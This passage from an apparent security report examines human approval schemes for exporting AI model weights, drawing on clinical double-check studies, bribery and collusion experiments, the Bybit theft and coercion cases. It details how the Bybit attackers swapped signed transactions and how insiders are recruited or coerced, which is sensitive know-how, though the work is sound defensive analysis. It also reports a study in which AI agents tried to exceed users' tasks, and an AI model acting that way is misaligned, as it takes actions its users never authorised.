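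Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses that did not require it. The odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for these doses than for those that nurses could have double-checked but did not, and the errors were less serious. This may be because nurses who ask for a second opinion want one and listen to it, or because more careful nurses ask more often. The study was observational, so it cannot separate these explanations.

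Other research suggests a modest benefit at best. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses when two nurses checked and 2.98 when one did. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, a systematic review found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the reviewed studies did not define independent checking or measure how often nurses did it.

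*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that staff made before the double-check and could still have corrected. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error.

An approver who reads "routine copy for the new data centre, same as last week" before checking the details of a request to copy weights is primed in the same way as a second nurse who has already heard the answer. Nurses are checking for honest mistakes, but a thief will write the request to look normal, so approvers may catch even less than nurses do.

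Two other differences favour the developer. A computer can compare a hash or an address without error, which leaves the approver to judge only whether the copy should happen. A second approver may deter a thief, who would have to give a colleague a false reason on the record. The hospital studies could not measure deterrence because they concern mistakes.

### Why honest approvers miss things

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists several barriers to double-checking, including frequent interruptions, high workloads, crowded wards, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that the check is unnecessary. Schwappach and colleagues add that double-checking can diffuse responsibility, because each person relies on the other to catch mistakes. Likewise, a requester may take less care because someone else will check, and an approver may assume that the requester, who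 knows the work, got it right.

Approvers find it even harder to refuse a request from someone senior. A junior engineer reviewing a vice-president's request has to weigh a small chance of stopping a theft against the near certainty of annoying someone powerful.

People who get frequent prompts learn to approve them without reading. *DuoLungo* (2026) studied Duo, a service that sends a notification to an employee's phone to confirm each login. Confirming took nearly eight seconds on average, and users found the system easy but annoying. In *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022), more than 90 per cent of participants did not want a notification for every login. A login prompt only requires employees to confirm that they are the one logging in, and they almost always are. If requests to export weights arrive in the same app, employees will bring the same habit to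 them, so export requests should look different from login prompts and use a different app.

People who use AI agents often approve actions without reading the prompts carefully. Of 16 users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 clicked "Always Allow" to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. One prompt showed a short command to run a setup script. The command looked routine, but the script could do anything its writer had put in it.

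Approvers of weight requests see fewer prompts and have more at stake, but they can lack context in the same way. "Copy to eval-west-2" means little to someone who has never worked with that cluster.

People who read a prompt still approve many bad actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents tried to go beyond the user's task. When prompted about these actions, one group of participants approved 40 per cent and another 46 per cent. A third group, which had written its own permission rules beforehand, approved 67 per cent. This does not show that writing rules makes people careless, because the rules had already settled some of the actions, so the third group answered a different mix of prompts.

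### One bad request in 5,000

The best of those groups refused about 60 per cent of the bad actions. Suppose an approver of weight requests does equally well and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of legitimate requests. Suppose also that engineers file 20 requests every working day, or 5,000 a year, and that one of the 5,000 comes from a thief. All these numbers except the 60 per cent are invented.

In five years the approver stops three thieves and lets two through. The approver also refuses about 250 legitimate requests, so about one refusal in 84 stops a thief.

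Someone who approved every request without reading it would be right 99.98 per cent of the time, while an approver who read each one would be right 99 per cent of the time and would block an honest colleague about once a week. A manager who judged approvers by accuracy, speed or complaints would therefore prefer the one who doesn't read the requests.

Approvers also get almost no practice at spotting bad requests, and nobody tells them about the ones they miss. If five people share the work, each sees a bad request about once in five years.

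This gets worse as the number of legitimate requests grows, because the number of thieves doesn't rise with the number of engineers who need a copy. The table assumes one bad request a year. Its last column uses 6.4 minutes, the average time a double-check took in the hospital that Westbrook and colleagues studied.

| Requests per working day | Share that are bad | Time for each, if approvers have one hour a day in all | Time needed at 6.4 minutes each |
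|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 500 | 30 minutes | 13 minutes a day |
| 20 | 1 in 5,000 | 3 minutes | 2 hours a day |
| 200 | 1 in 50,000 | 18 seconds | 21 hours a day |

A developer with 200 requests a day would need about three full-time reviewers. It is more likely to assign the reviews to engineers who have other work, and they will spend 18 seconds or less on each request.

Adding a second approver, also with a 60 per cent catch rate, raises the chance of stopping the thief to 84 per cent if the two judge independently. The chance is 72 per cent if the second follows the first half the time, and stays at 60 per cent if the second always does. The developer pays for two people's time in every case, which is another reason to keep their answers hidden from each other, as suggested for full copies at SL3.

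A thief who can ask again after a refusal is more likely to succeed. Three tries against one such approver give a 78 per cent chance of at least one success. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which used simulated approvers to test approval designs for AI agents, describes limits on the number of requests, a rule that only one request may be pending, and a lockout after refusals. These reduce the thief's chances, but an imperfect person still decides each remaining request. The first refusal should therefore bring in security staff, as with an AI reviewer.

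### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The money was in an account that needed signatures from at least three people, and the thieves had three genuine signatures.

The account was a cold wallet, meaning Bybit kept its signing keys on devices disconnected from the internet. To move money, Bybit's staff used a web page belonging to an outside company, Safe. One person proposed a payment on the page and signed it with a key held in a small hardware device. Others saw the pending payment on the same page and added their signatures. Once the payment had enough signatures, anyone could send it to the Ethereum network, which would carry it out.

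The attackers started with Safe. Elastic's *Bit ByBit* dates the first break-in to 4 February, when a Safe developer ran a malicious program, probably after a message from a stranger. The next day the attackers used the developer's open session to enter Safe's AWS account. They tried and failed to register their own login device there, but the session gave them the access they needed. On 18 February they placed two programs of their own on the Ethereum network, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*.

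They also altered the script that ran Safe's page in the signers' browsers. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, written for the security company NCC Group, reconstruct what the altered script did:

1. It checked whether the account was Bybit's. For all other customers, the page worked normally.
2. When a Bybit signer went to approve a transfer, the script saved a copy of the transfer and sent a different transaction to the signer's device.
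3. The signer approved, and the device signed the attackers' transaction.
4. The script put the saved details back beside the new signature, so the page showed the next signer an ordinary transfer too.

A shared account of this kind is a small program on the Ethereum network. It stores the address of another program, which contains the account's rules, including how many signatures a payment needs. The attackers' transaction replaced that address with the address of a program they had written, which let them empty the account without further signatures from Bybit. They took 401,347 ether, the network's currency, and smaller amounts of other assets.

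The signers' only chance to notice was on their hardware devices, which received the real transaction and could have shown it. CertiK reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said afterwards that the address on the page had looked right and that he had not checked the data on the device.

It is unclear whether checking would have helped. The attackers had disguised the change of program as a transfer of zero tokens, and Rivas and colleagues point out that a signer would have seen long strings of code either way. The clearest sign of the attack was a field that read 1 where an ordinary payment has 0. In January, Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction with a 1 in that field, so even a signer who knew the code might have let this one pass.

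Investigators from the security company Sygnia traced the altered script to Safe's cloud storage and found no break-in at Bybit itself, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blames North Korea for the theft. As with the Ronin bridge, one break-in was enough to produce every signature, but this time the attackers did not need to get hold of the keys.

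Attackers had used the same trick in October 2024 to take about $50 million from Radiant Capital. CertiK notes that the signers had also simulated the transaction, and the simulation looked normal.

Bybit's loss was the largest cryptocurrency theft until October 2026, when thieves took $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance (Poireault, 2026, *Binance Hit by Record-Breaking $6.3bn Hack in Largest Crypto Heist*). They had taken over several employees' devices and used stolen credentials with Binance's internal signing service (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*). Binance said it lost valuable time because it had to invent procedures for revoking access while the money was leaving. A developer can rehearse revoking access to its weights before it needs to.

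### A display the attacker does not control

A theft of weights could follow the Bybit pattern closely. If approvers use an internal web page, an attacker who gets into a maintainer's account could make the page show "copy test model to evaluation cluster" while the approver's security key signs "copy newest model to address X". Binding the approval to the operation, as described earlier, doesn't prevent this, because the signature matches the attacker's operation, just as Bybit's signatures matched the attackers' transaction.

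The approver therefore needs a device that works out from the data what it is about to sign and shows that on its own screen, without relying on the web page or the approver's laptop. Rivas and colleagues think a hardware device that displays readable transactions can protect signers even when attackers fully control their laptops.

*Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) explains that European payment rules require a bank customer's approval code to be specific to the amount and the payee, and to become invalid if either changes. The paper's design for cryptocurrency exchanges goes further by having several independent signers each decode the effects of the exact transaction.

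An approval screen has to show something the approver can judge. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) showed 30 people, most of them experienced, mock requests from a popular cryptocurrency wallet. They signed a phishing request 40 per cent of the time and a normal login 47 per cent of the time. They signed a suspicious request as often as a routine spending permission, 43 per cent of the time. Qin and Duan then built a display that explained each request in plain language and pointed out the risks. In a test with 128 people, those who used it identified risky requests more accurately than those with the ordinary screen, and found the work less demanding.

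Approval requests are easier to describe in plain language for weights than for cryptocurrency, because there are few operations. Rivas and colleagues criticise Bybit for using a general-purpose account that could run any code when it needed only simple transfers. A developer's approval device could recognise about five operations, such as "copy model M to site S", and refuse to sign anything else.

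People can't recognize a model from its 64-character hash, so the device also has to show the model's name, which it looks up in a signed list that nobody can change alone. An attacker who can edit the list could make the newest model appear under the name of a harmless one.

The device's software is the remaining weak point. If every approver has the same type of device, a bad update from its maker could deceive all of them at once. One approver could use a device from another maker, or a separate machine with a command-line tool that a different team maintains. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* similarly concludes that several independent channels should validate each transaction. A policy check in the copying service is another such channel, since it can reject an address outside the list of permitted destinations, whatever the approvers saw.

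None of this helps an approver who doesn't look at the screen, and Zhou had a second screen in his hand. Instead of accepting a single tap, the device could show four destinations and ask the approver to pick the one they expect. Someone approving out of habit would get this wrong most of the time.

### Getting approvers to look

The easiest remedy is to reduce the number of requests. In simulations with approvers who became more careless with each prompt, *Approve What, Exactly?* found that cutting prompts helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered. This is weak evidence because the rate at which approvers tired was assumed, but the arithmetic above supports the same conclusion. Approving the loading software once and giving researchers a limited-output server, both described earlier, might cut a developer's requests from 20 a day to two.

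A lab should not reduce the number of requests its approvers see by letting a program learn from past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission prompts, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, and a program that learned from such approvals would repeat the same carelessness.

Test requests give approvers the practice they lack. Security staff file a realistic false request, for example to copy a model to an address one letter away from a real one, and see whether the approvers refuse it. AWS's test requests, described earlier, only show who still responds.

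The closest evidence for this remedy comes from hospitals. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff worked through a simulated case with eight planted errors and hazards. Half of them caught six or more, but they caught the wrong drug strength or form only 55 per cent of the time, and the median participant carried out one of the seven steps of the double-check. The exercise revealed weaknesses that a signed checklist would have hidden, but it did not measure whether staff made fewer errors afterwards.

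With one test a week, about one in 100 requests an approver team sees would be false, instead of one in 5,000. After a year the developer would have about 50 results. If the approvers caught 30, their estimated catch rate would be 60 per cent, give or take 14 points. In a team of five, each person would have had only about ten tests, too few to rank individuals, so a missed test should lead to a conversation or a better approval screen instead of a bad performance review.

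The copying service must be unable to carry out a test request, even if everyone approves it. Security staff should record each test in a sealed list beforehand, because otherwise a thief whose request failed could say it had been a test. Approvers should report every suspicious request at once, without guessing whether it is a test.

Expertise helps when it matches the decision. In the opioid simulation, nurses and healthcare assistants more often checked expiry dates and chose the right syringe, while doctors more often spotted allergies. When weights are copied to a new cloud, one approver could come from the team that runs the destination and another from security. Long use of a system may be a poor substitute for relevant expertise. Of the 30 participants in Qin and Duan's test, 77 per cent had used wallets for more than a year, yet 40 per cent signed the phishing request.

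There is less evidence for requiring approvers to write reasons. If the box accepts any text, they will soon type "ok" or "approved as discussed". It is better to ask approvers, before they see the requester's explanation, to write down which model they expect to move, where it should go and why. The system then compares the model and destination with the request. This makes the check closer to independent, but only if the approver has another source of information, such as a project plan or a phone call to the team at the destination.

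A request can also look harmless alone but be dangerous as part of a series, such as ten requests that each move a tenth of a model. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen for AI agents that links each request to the earlier ones and shows their combined effect. For weights, the screen could show how much of each model has already gone to the same destination, and how many copies the same engineer has requested that month.

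## Collusion, bribery and coercion

A k-of-n rule stops fewer than k approvers from stealing the weights, whether they are willing or coerced, but it does not stop k of them. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a dishonest engineer who is one of the five approvers needs two others to agree. The system then copies the weights and logs the copy as properly approved. Better approval screens do not help, because these approvers already understand what they are approving.

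A thief who tries to bribe several approvers risks being reported by each one, which is usually a greater obstacle than the money. A rival could offer three approvers a million dollars each and still spend far less than it costs to train a frontier model.

Suppose a thief sounds out approvers one at a time. Each has a 20 per cent chance of joining and a 30 per cent chance of reporting the approach, and otherwise declines and keeps quiet. (These figures are invented.) The thief finds one accomplice before anyone reports 40 per cent of the time, since 20 is 40 per cent of 50. If a is the chance of joining, r is the chance of reporting and there are plenty of people to ask, the chance of finding k accomplices before the first report is:

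(a / (a + r))ᵏ

This gives a 16 per cent chance of finding two accomplices and a 6.4 per cent chance of finding three. If staff report approaches twice as often, the chance of finding three falls to 1.6 per cent. Encouraging staff to report approaches can therefore help as much as adding an approver.

The formula assumes that each person decides alone. Several experiments have tested whether people do.

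### Are two people harder to corrupt than one?

Economists use the term "four-eyes principle" for a rule that two officials must agree. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this rule on 192 people in Munich. One participant, playing a company, could send an official a bribe of up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then do the company a favour or keep the money without doing it. The favour gave the company 16 units and cost the official 4 and the public 24. The experimenter took the public's 24 units from other participants or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

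In some groups two officials decided together, and either could veto the deal. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect. The same people played together for ten rounds.

With one official, 25 per cent of the possible corrupt deals succeeded, compared with 42 per cent when two officials split the bribe and 47 per cent when each of the two received the full amount. If two officials had each been corrupt as often as the single official and had decided independently, about 6 per cent would have succeeded. Schikora attributes the increase to two people being better than one at working out that returning favours would keep the bribes coming.

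Other experiments found that a second person sometimes reduced corruption. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, required two people on the briber's side to agree to pay. This made no difference when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that the four-eyes principle significantly reduced corruption by making a deal more uncertain. The benefit disappeared when a go-between knew the lowest bribe the official would take.

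One possible reason for the conflict is that Schikora's officials could talk to each other, while Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's bribers could not. Horten (2018) tested this with 177 people in a student paper at the University of Passau, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*. A bribe worked only if two officials accepted it, and half the groups could chat for 30 seconds first.

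Chatting hardly changed how often each official accepted a bribe, which was 50 per cent of the time without it and 52 per cent with it. But both officials accepted the same bribe 25 per cent of the time without the chat, as independent decisions would produce, and 41 per cent of the time with it. Chatting let them settle on the same answer, and they also agreed to refuse more often. The evidence is weak, because participants played for snacks and the statistical test treated repeated decisions by the same people as independent.

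People can also collude without talking to each other. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, paired people in Germany for 20 rounds of a dice game. The first player rolled in private and reported a number. The second saw that number, then also rolled in private and reported a number. If the two reports matched, each player received that number in euros. Otherwise, neither got anything.

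In a dice game that paid two players when they reported the same roll, honest pairs would match 16.7 per cent of the time. The pairs reported a match 81.5 per cent of the time, while people who played both roles alone reported one 55 per cent of the time. In one pair, both players reported 4 for five rounds. Then the second player answered a 4 with a 6, apparently to suggest a more profitable number. British pairs tested later lied about as often.

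The second player is in much the same position as an approver, who sees a colleague's statement and decides whether to confirm it. When the second player earned a flat €1 whatever happened, matches fell to about 42 per cent, which supports the earlier advice against paying reviewers a bonus when a model launches. But 42 per cent is still well above the rate honest reporting would produce, so some people lied purely to help a partner.

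*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), a review of 123 experimental conditions with 10,923 participants, found that people lied more when their partners did, as a task went on, and when more money was at stake, although doubling the payments had made no difference in Weisel and Shalvi's British test. People lied less when their lies hurt outsiders. A company can use this last result by telling approvers plainly what a thief could do with the model.

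These games probably make people look easier to corrupt than they are, because players did not risk prison and the briber did not have to approach the second official separately and risk being reported. The games do show that a developer cannot reliably estimate the chance that two approvers are both corrupt by multiplying their individual chances, but they don't show that adding a second approver makes theft more likely.

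### How attackers recruit people

RAND describes several ways to gain someone's help, and notes that attackers need not reveal who they are or what they want. An intelligence service can pose as a journalist to an engineer who thinks the company is too secretive, or as a campaigner to one who thinks AI is moving too fast. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade, was recruited through her opposition to US policy in Central America, so a pay rise would not have prevented her spying.

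An attacker may disguise a bribe by paying an engineer to try a demonstration product that contains malicious software. The approach often begins with professional contact, such as a business proposal, an academic collaboration or a conversation at a conference, and sometimes with a romance.

An attacker can also create grounds for blackmail. They persuade someone to do a small favour, such as copying one harmless file, and then threaten to expose it unless the person does something worse. An employee who expects to lose their job over the first favour has a strong reason to continue. A company can give employees an alternative to complying by promising lenient treatment to those who report early.

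Some attackers plant an agent by training a promising candidate before the candidate applies for a job. Because many employers look for similar qualifications, one trained agent can apply to several AI companies. This is expensive, but the attacker doesn't have to bribe an existing employee, who might report the approach.

Bribery can work at scale without this subtlety. Criminals paid overseas customer support agents at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, to share customers' records. According to BeyondMachines (2025), the theft affected 69,461 people. Fortune (2025) reported that the company refused to pay a $20 million ransom and expected the breach to cost $180 million to $400 million.

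According to Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker* (2025), Coinbase had noticed some of the bribed agents collecting information they didn't need for their jobs, and had dismissed them, months before it received a ransom demand in May 2025. It recognised the cases as a single campaign only when the demand arrived. An AI developer that finds one bribed approver should assume that the same attacker has approached the others, and should suspend exports until it has asked them about this.

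### Force

Someone who can transfer a fortune alone is a target for kidnappers. *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an estimate by Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, that violent thefts had cost victims $30 million in 2026 by early August. On 8 January, five men held a couple and their three children in their home near Le Mans, France, for 40 minutes to get a cryptocurrency access code. Police detained seven people in November, according to *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto* (Loupia, 2026).

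The organisers may never meet the victims. French police arrested four people in September on suspicion of ordering such attacks. Three of them allegedly ran the network through social media from their prison cells, according to *La gendarmerie démantèle un réseau d’enlèvements liés aux cryptomonnaies* (Loupia, 2026).

A quorum makes coercion harder, because one approver cannot deliver the weights even under duress. Attackers have to seize several people at once, or force one victim to deceive the others by telephone. The protection depends partly on attackers knowing about the rule before they choose a victim, so a company can safely publish that no single employee can export a model, and this helps protect its staff.

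But the two-terabyte transfer between clouds described earlier takes less than 40 minutes, so if the remaining approvals come quickly, the attackers could have the weights before they leave the house.

RAND notes that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives, threaten to stab them, and threaten their friends and relatives. States can do more, and Russia has been accused of forcing Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening their families. Such a threat can last for months without causing an absence that colleagues would notice.

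### An order from the top

A chief executive could tell five approvers to send a model to a friendly government or to an investor's company. The approvers have separate phones, logins and offices, but the chief executive can dismiss them all. The quorum then provides little protection, because one person can obtain every signature.

If each approver independently had a 10 per cent chance of refusing (an invented figure), a 3-of-5 rule would stop the order less than 1 per cent of the time and a 5-of-5 rule about 41 per cent of the time. A high threshold therefore protects against leaders but causes many more delays. Adding one required approver whom the chief executive can neither dismiss nor reward would usually be better.

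An executive might also get around the approval process by ordering an administrator to change the list of approvers, calling the transfer an emergency, or replacing anyone who objects and asking again a week later. The outside approver therefore has to approve changes to the approval system as well.

Sometimes the leaders themselves are under pressure. RAND describes attackers who gain leverage over a whole organization through investments or grants that look innocent at first. An investor might promote a partnership that gives another institution legitimate access to the company's systems, without anyone inside realising anything was wrong. In other cases an organization's executives agree to provide access, often covertly and sometimes for money.

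A government can coerce approvers with a legally binding order. In 2013 a US court ordered Ladar Levison, who owned the encrypted email service Lavabit, to hand over a key that protected all its customers' traffic. Levison resisted until the judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, then surrendered the key and closed the service. At first he could not legally explain why he had closed it. Requiring three Lavabit employees to agree would have changed little, because the court could have ordered all three to comply.

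Approvers should not be expected to defy a valid court order. They can check that the order is genuine, that it covers this model, and that a lawyer has had the chance to contest it. If an official phones the chief executive and asks for a copy of the weights without an order, the approvers can insist on one.

### Testing the defences

Few common defences work against all three of bribery, force and orders from senior leadership. The ratings below are judgements based on the experiments and the reasoning that follows.

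| Defence | Against bribery | Against force | Against an order from the top | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing approvers at random | Strong, if nobody can try again | Some | None if they share a boss | Approvers may not know the work |
| Rotating approvers | Some | Little | None | Training and vetting more people |
| Approvers in other organizations or countries | Some | Strong against gangs | Strong | Slower answers and more places to guard |
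| A delay in which others can object | Strong if somebody looks | Strong | Some | Urgent work waits |
| Silent duress signals | None | Some | None | False alarms and regular practice |
| Secrecy about who approves | Little against colleagues | Some | None | Harder to audit |
| Logs that colluders cannot alter | Deters some people | Little | Deters some leaders | Outsiders must read them |
| Protection for those who refuse | Some | None | Some | Some unjustified refusals |

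### Choosing approvers unpredictably

Germany's government introduced staff rotation in the late 1990s as a precaution against corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested this by comparing fixed pairs of bribers and officials with pairs that changed at random in each of 30 rounds. Each accepted bribe had a 0.3 per cent chance of being discovered, in which case both players were disqualified and lost their earnings. With rotation, average bribes were 43.7 per cent lower and there were two thirds fewer corrupt decisions.

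Most later experiments also found that rotation makes officials less corrupt, but it does not always deter bribers. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned fewer favours to strangers, but only the German bribers offered significantly less. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation reduced how many officials accepted bribes but did not change the share of companies offering them.

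Customs services use similar measures. In a 2003 declaration quoted by U4, an anti-corruption research centre, the World Customs Organization's members recommended dividing functions among staff, rotating assignments and allocating work at random.

Choosing approvers at random is the stronger measure for weights because a thief cannot wait until a colluding colleague is on shift. Suppose an engineer needs approval from two of ten colleagues and has bribed two of them. If the engineer can choose the approvers, approval is certain. If the system chooses at random, only one of the 45 possible pairs consists of the two bribed colleagues. The engineer would have to bribe eight of the ten for a better than even chance of approval.

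This advantage disappears if the engineer can see the chosen names, withdraw the request and file it again. Within 31 attempts, the engineer has about an even chance of drawing the bribed pair. The system should therefore hide the names and draw replacements at random when an approver doesn't answer. Security staff should investigate withdrawn requests as they do refusals, and look into requests filed when most of the pool is on holiday.

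Abbink notes that rotation in public offices has drawbacks, since people have to settle into each new job and training them in more kinds of work is expensive. A randomly chosen approver may also know nothing about the destination. A developer could keep one approver from the team that runs the destination and choose the other at random. NIST's advice to rotate duties would then apply mainly to the approver from that team, whom a thief could more easily identify and befriend.

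Keeping approvers' identities secret makes a bribe or a kidnapping harder to plan. Results from Fan and colleagues suggest that this protection lasts only until someone with inside knowledge helps the briber. Colleagues will usually know who the approvers are, so secrecy mostly works against outsiders. A developer can avoid identifying approvers in job titles, conference biographies and public records, and can protect their home addresses. The records stolen from Coinbase included customers' balances and images of identity documents, which would help a criminal decide whom to rob.

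Auditors should know who the approvers are, even if this is kept secret from everyone else outside the security team. Otherwise, nobody outside the team could notice if all the approvers were friends of the same executive.

### Approvers whom one boss or one state cannot reach

An approver at another organization does not report to the developer's managers, and a bribed engineer is less likely to know them. An auditor, a university or a non-profit body could hold this role for rare acts such as exporting a model to a new company. The outside approver needs enough information to judge the request and enough independence to refuse it, so the developer should not be able to cancel the contract at short notice. An auditor that gets most of its income from one AI company is not independent of that company.

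Putting approvers in different countries makes it harder for one gang to seize them together. If no country contains k holders, a single government may also be unable to compel enough of them. This is more useful for a divided backup key than for a running model, because a state can seize machines on its territory and may not need anyone's approval. Several governments may act together, and the developer has to guard the approvers in each place.

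A country's reputation for corruption is a poor basis for choosing approvers. In an experiment in ECONtribute's *Biases About Bribery in Certain Countries Facilitate Corruption*, participants expected 42 per cent of Americans playing officials to accept bribes, and 56 per cent did; they expected 47 per cent of Russians to accept, and 33 per cent did. A developer should instead ask which courts, police and employers can put pressure on each approver, and whether a hostile state can reach the approver's relatives. It should use the answers to offer protection, since excluding people because of their families would be unfair and would drive them to hide those connections.

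### Time to object

With a waiting period, a thief must persuade k people and also avoid objections from anyone else. Suppose ten colleagues outside the quorum are notified of each export, and each has a 20 per cent chance of noticing that something is wrong. If they judge independently, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will notice. RAND's 24-hour wait for sensitive code changes is based on the same idea.

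Any one approver should be able to stop the transfer, as with the delayed exports described earlier. The approvers should not all report to the requester's manager, who could tell them all that the export is routine. If the order comes from top executives, a delay gives an approver time to call a board member or a lawyer, but it has little effect if the chief executive can shorten it.

A waiting period also protects people from violence. If an approval must stand for a full working day before it takes effect, kidnappers have to hold their victims overnight, which raises the chance that someone will notice an absent employee, an unanswered call or a child missing from school. The company should therefore make the wait impossible to waive, to protect potential victims as well as itself.

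A silent duress signal lets a coerced approver call for help. The approver has two PINs. One gives a real approval, and the other appears to do the same but alerts security staff and blocks the transfer. If every export normally takes several hours, the attackers won't find it unusual that no files arrive right away. Without the delay, the system would need to send convincing fake files, which the attackers might test before releasing anyone.

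The duress alert should go to a small team trained to involve the police without calling the victim. The duress PIN should be easy to remember under stress but hard to enter by mistyping the normal one. People need to practise using it, and some will be too frightened to try. Duress signals are useless against bribery because a willing accomplice won't send one. They also don't help against a chief executive, unless the alert goes to someone the executive doesn't control.

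### Records and refusals

An approval log cannot bring back a stolen model, but people behave differently when they expect someone to find out. In an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026, *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*) found that bribery fell substantially when a separate participant could detect, report and punish it.

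This deterrent needs the uneditable log described earlier and an outside auditor who reads it. Neither will deter a planted agent who plans to leave the country the day after the theft.

Relying on colluders to expose one another is risky. A paper by Schikora describes two earlier experiments in which letting people blow the whistle increased the number of successful corrupt deals, plausibly because partners who can expose each other can enforce their bargain. In an article for *Scientific American*, Leib suggests policies that forgive people for their part in wrongdoing when they come forward. This gives an accomplice a reason to report the group instead of just threatening to. However, some guilty people would go unpunished, and a company may have to limit the offer to those who report before any weights leave the company.

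Approvers who refuse need protection too, because colleagues may like them less for checking. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2023) had participants report their own performance to a leader who could verify it. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral and trustworthy. An approver who wants to be liked by the engineers therefore has a reason to approve requests without careful checks.

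The system can reduce this pressure by telling the requester only that a request failed, without naming who refused. If approvers are selected at random, an executive would struggle to work out whom to blame. The full record would go to the auditor, who could ask about a pattern of refusals. Requiring the board's agreement before a manager can dismiss, demote or reassign an approver within a year of a refusal would give approvers some added security, especially those whose right to live in the country depends on their job. Poor performers might refuse a request to gain that protection, so the board would still have to judge some cases.
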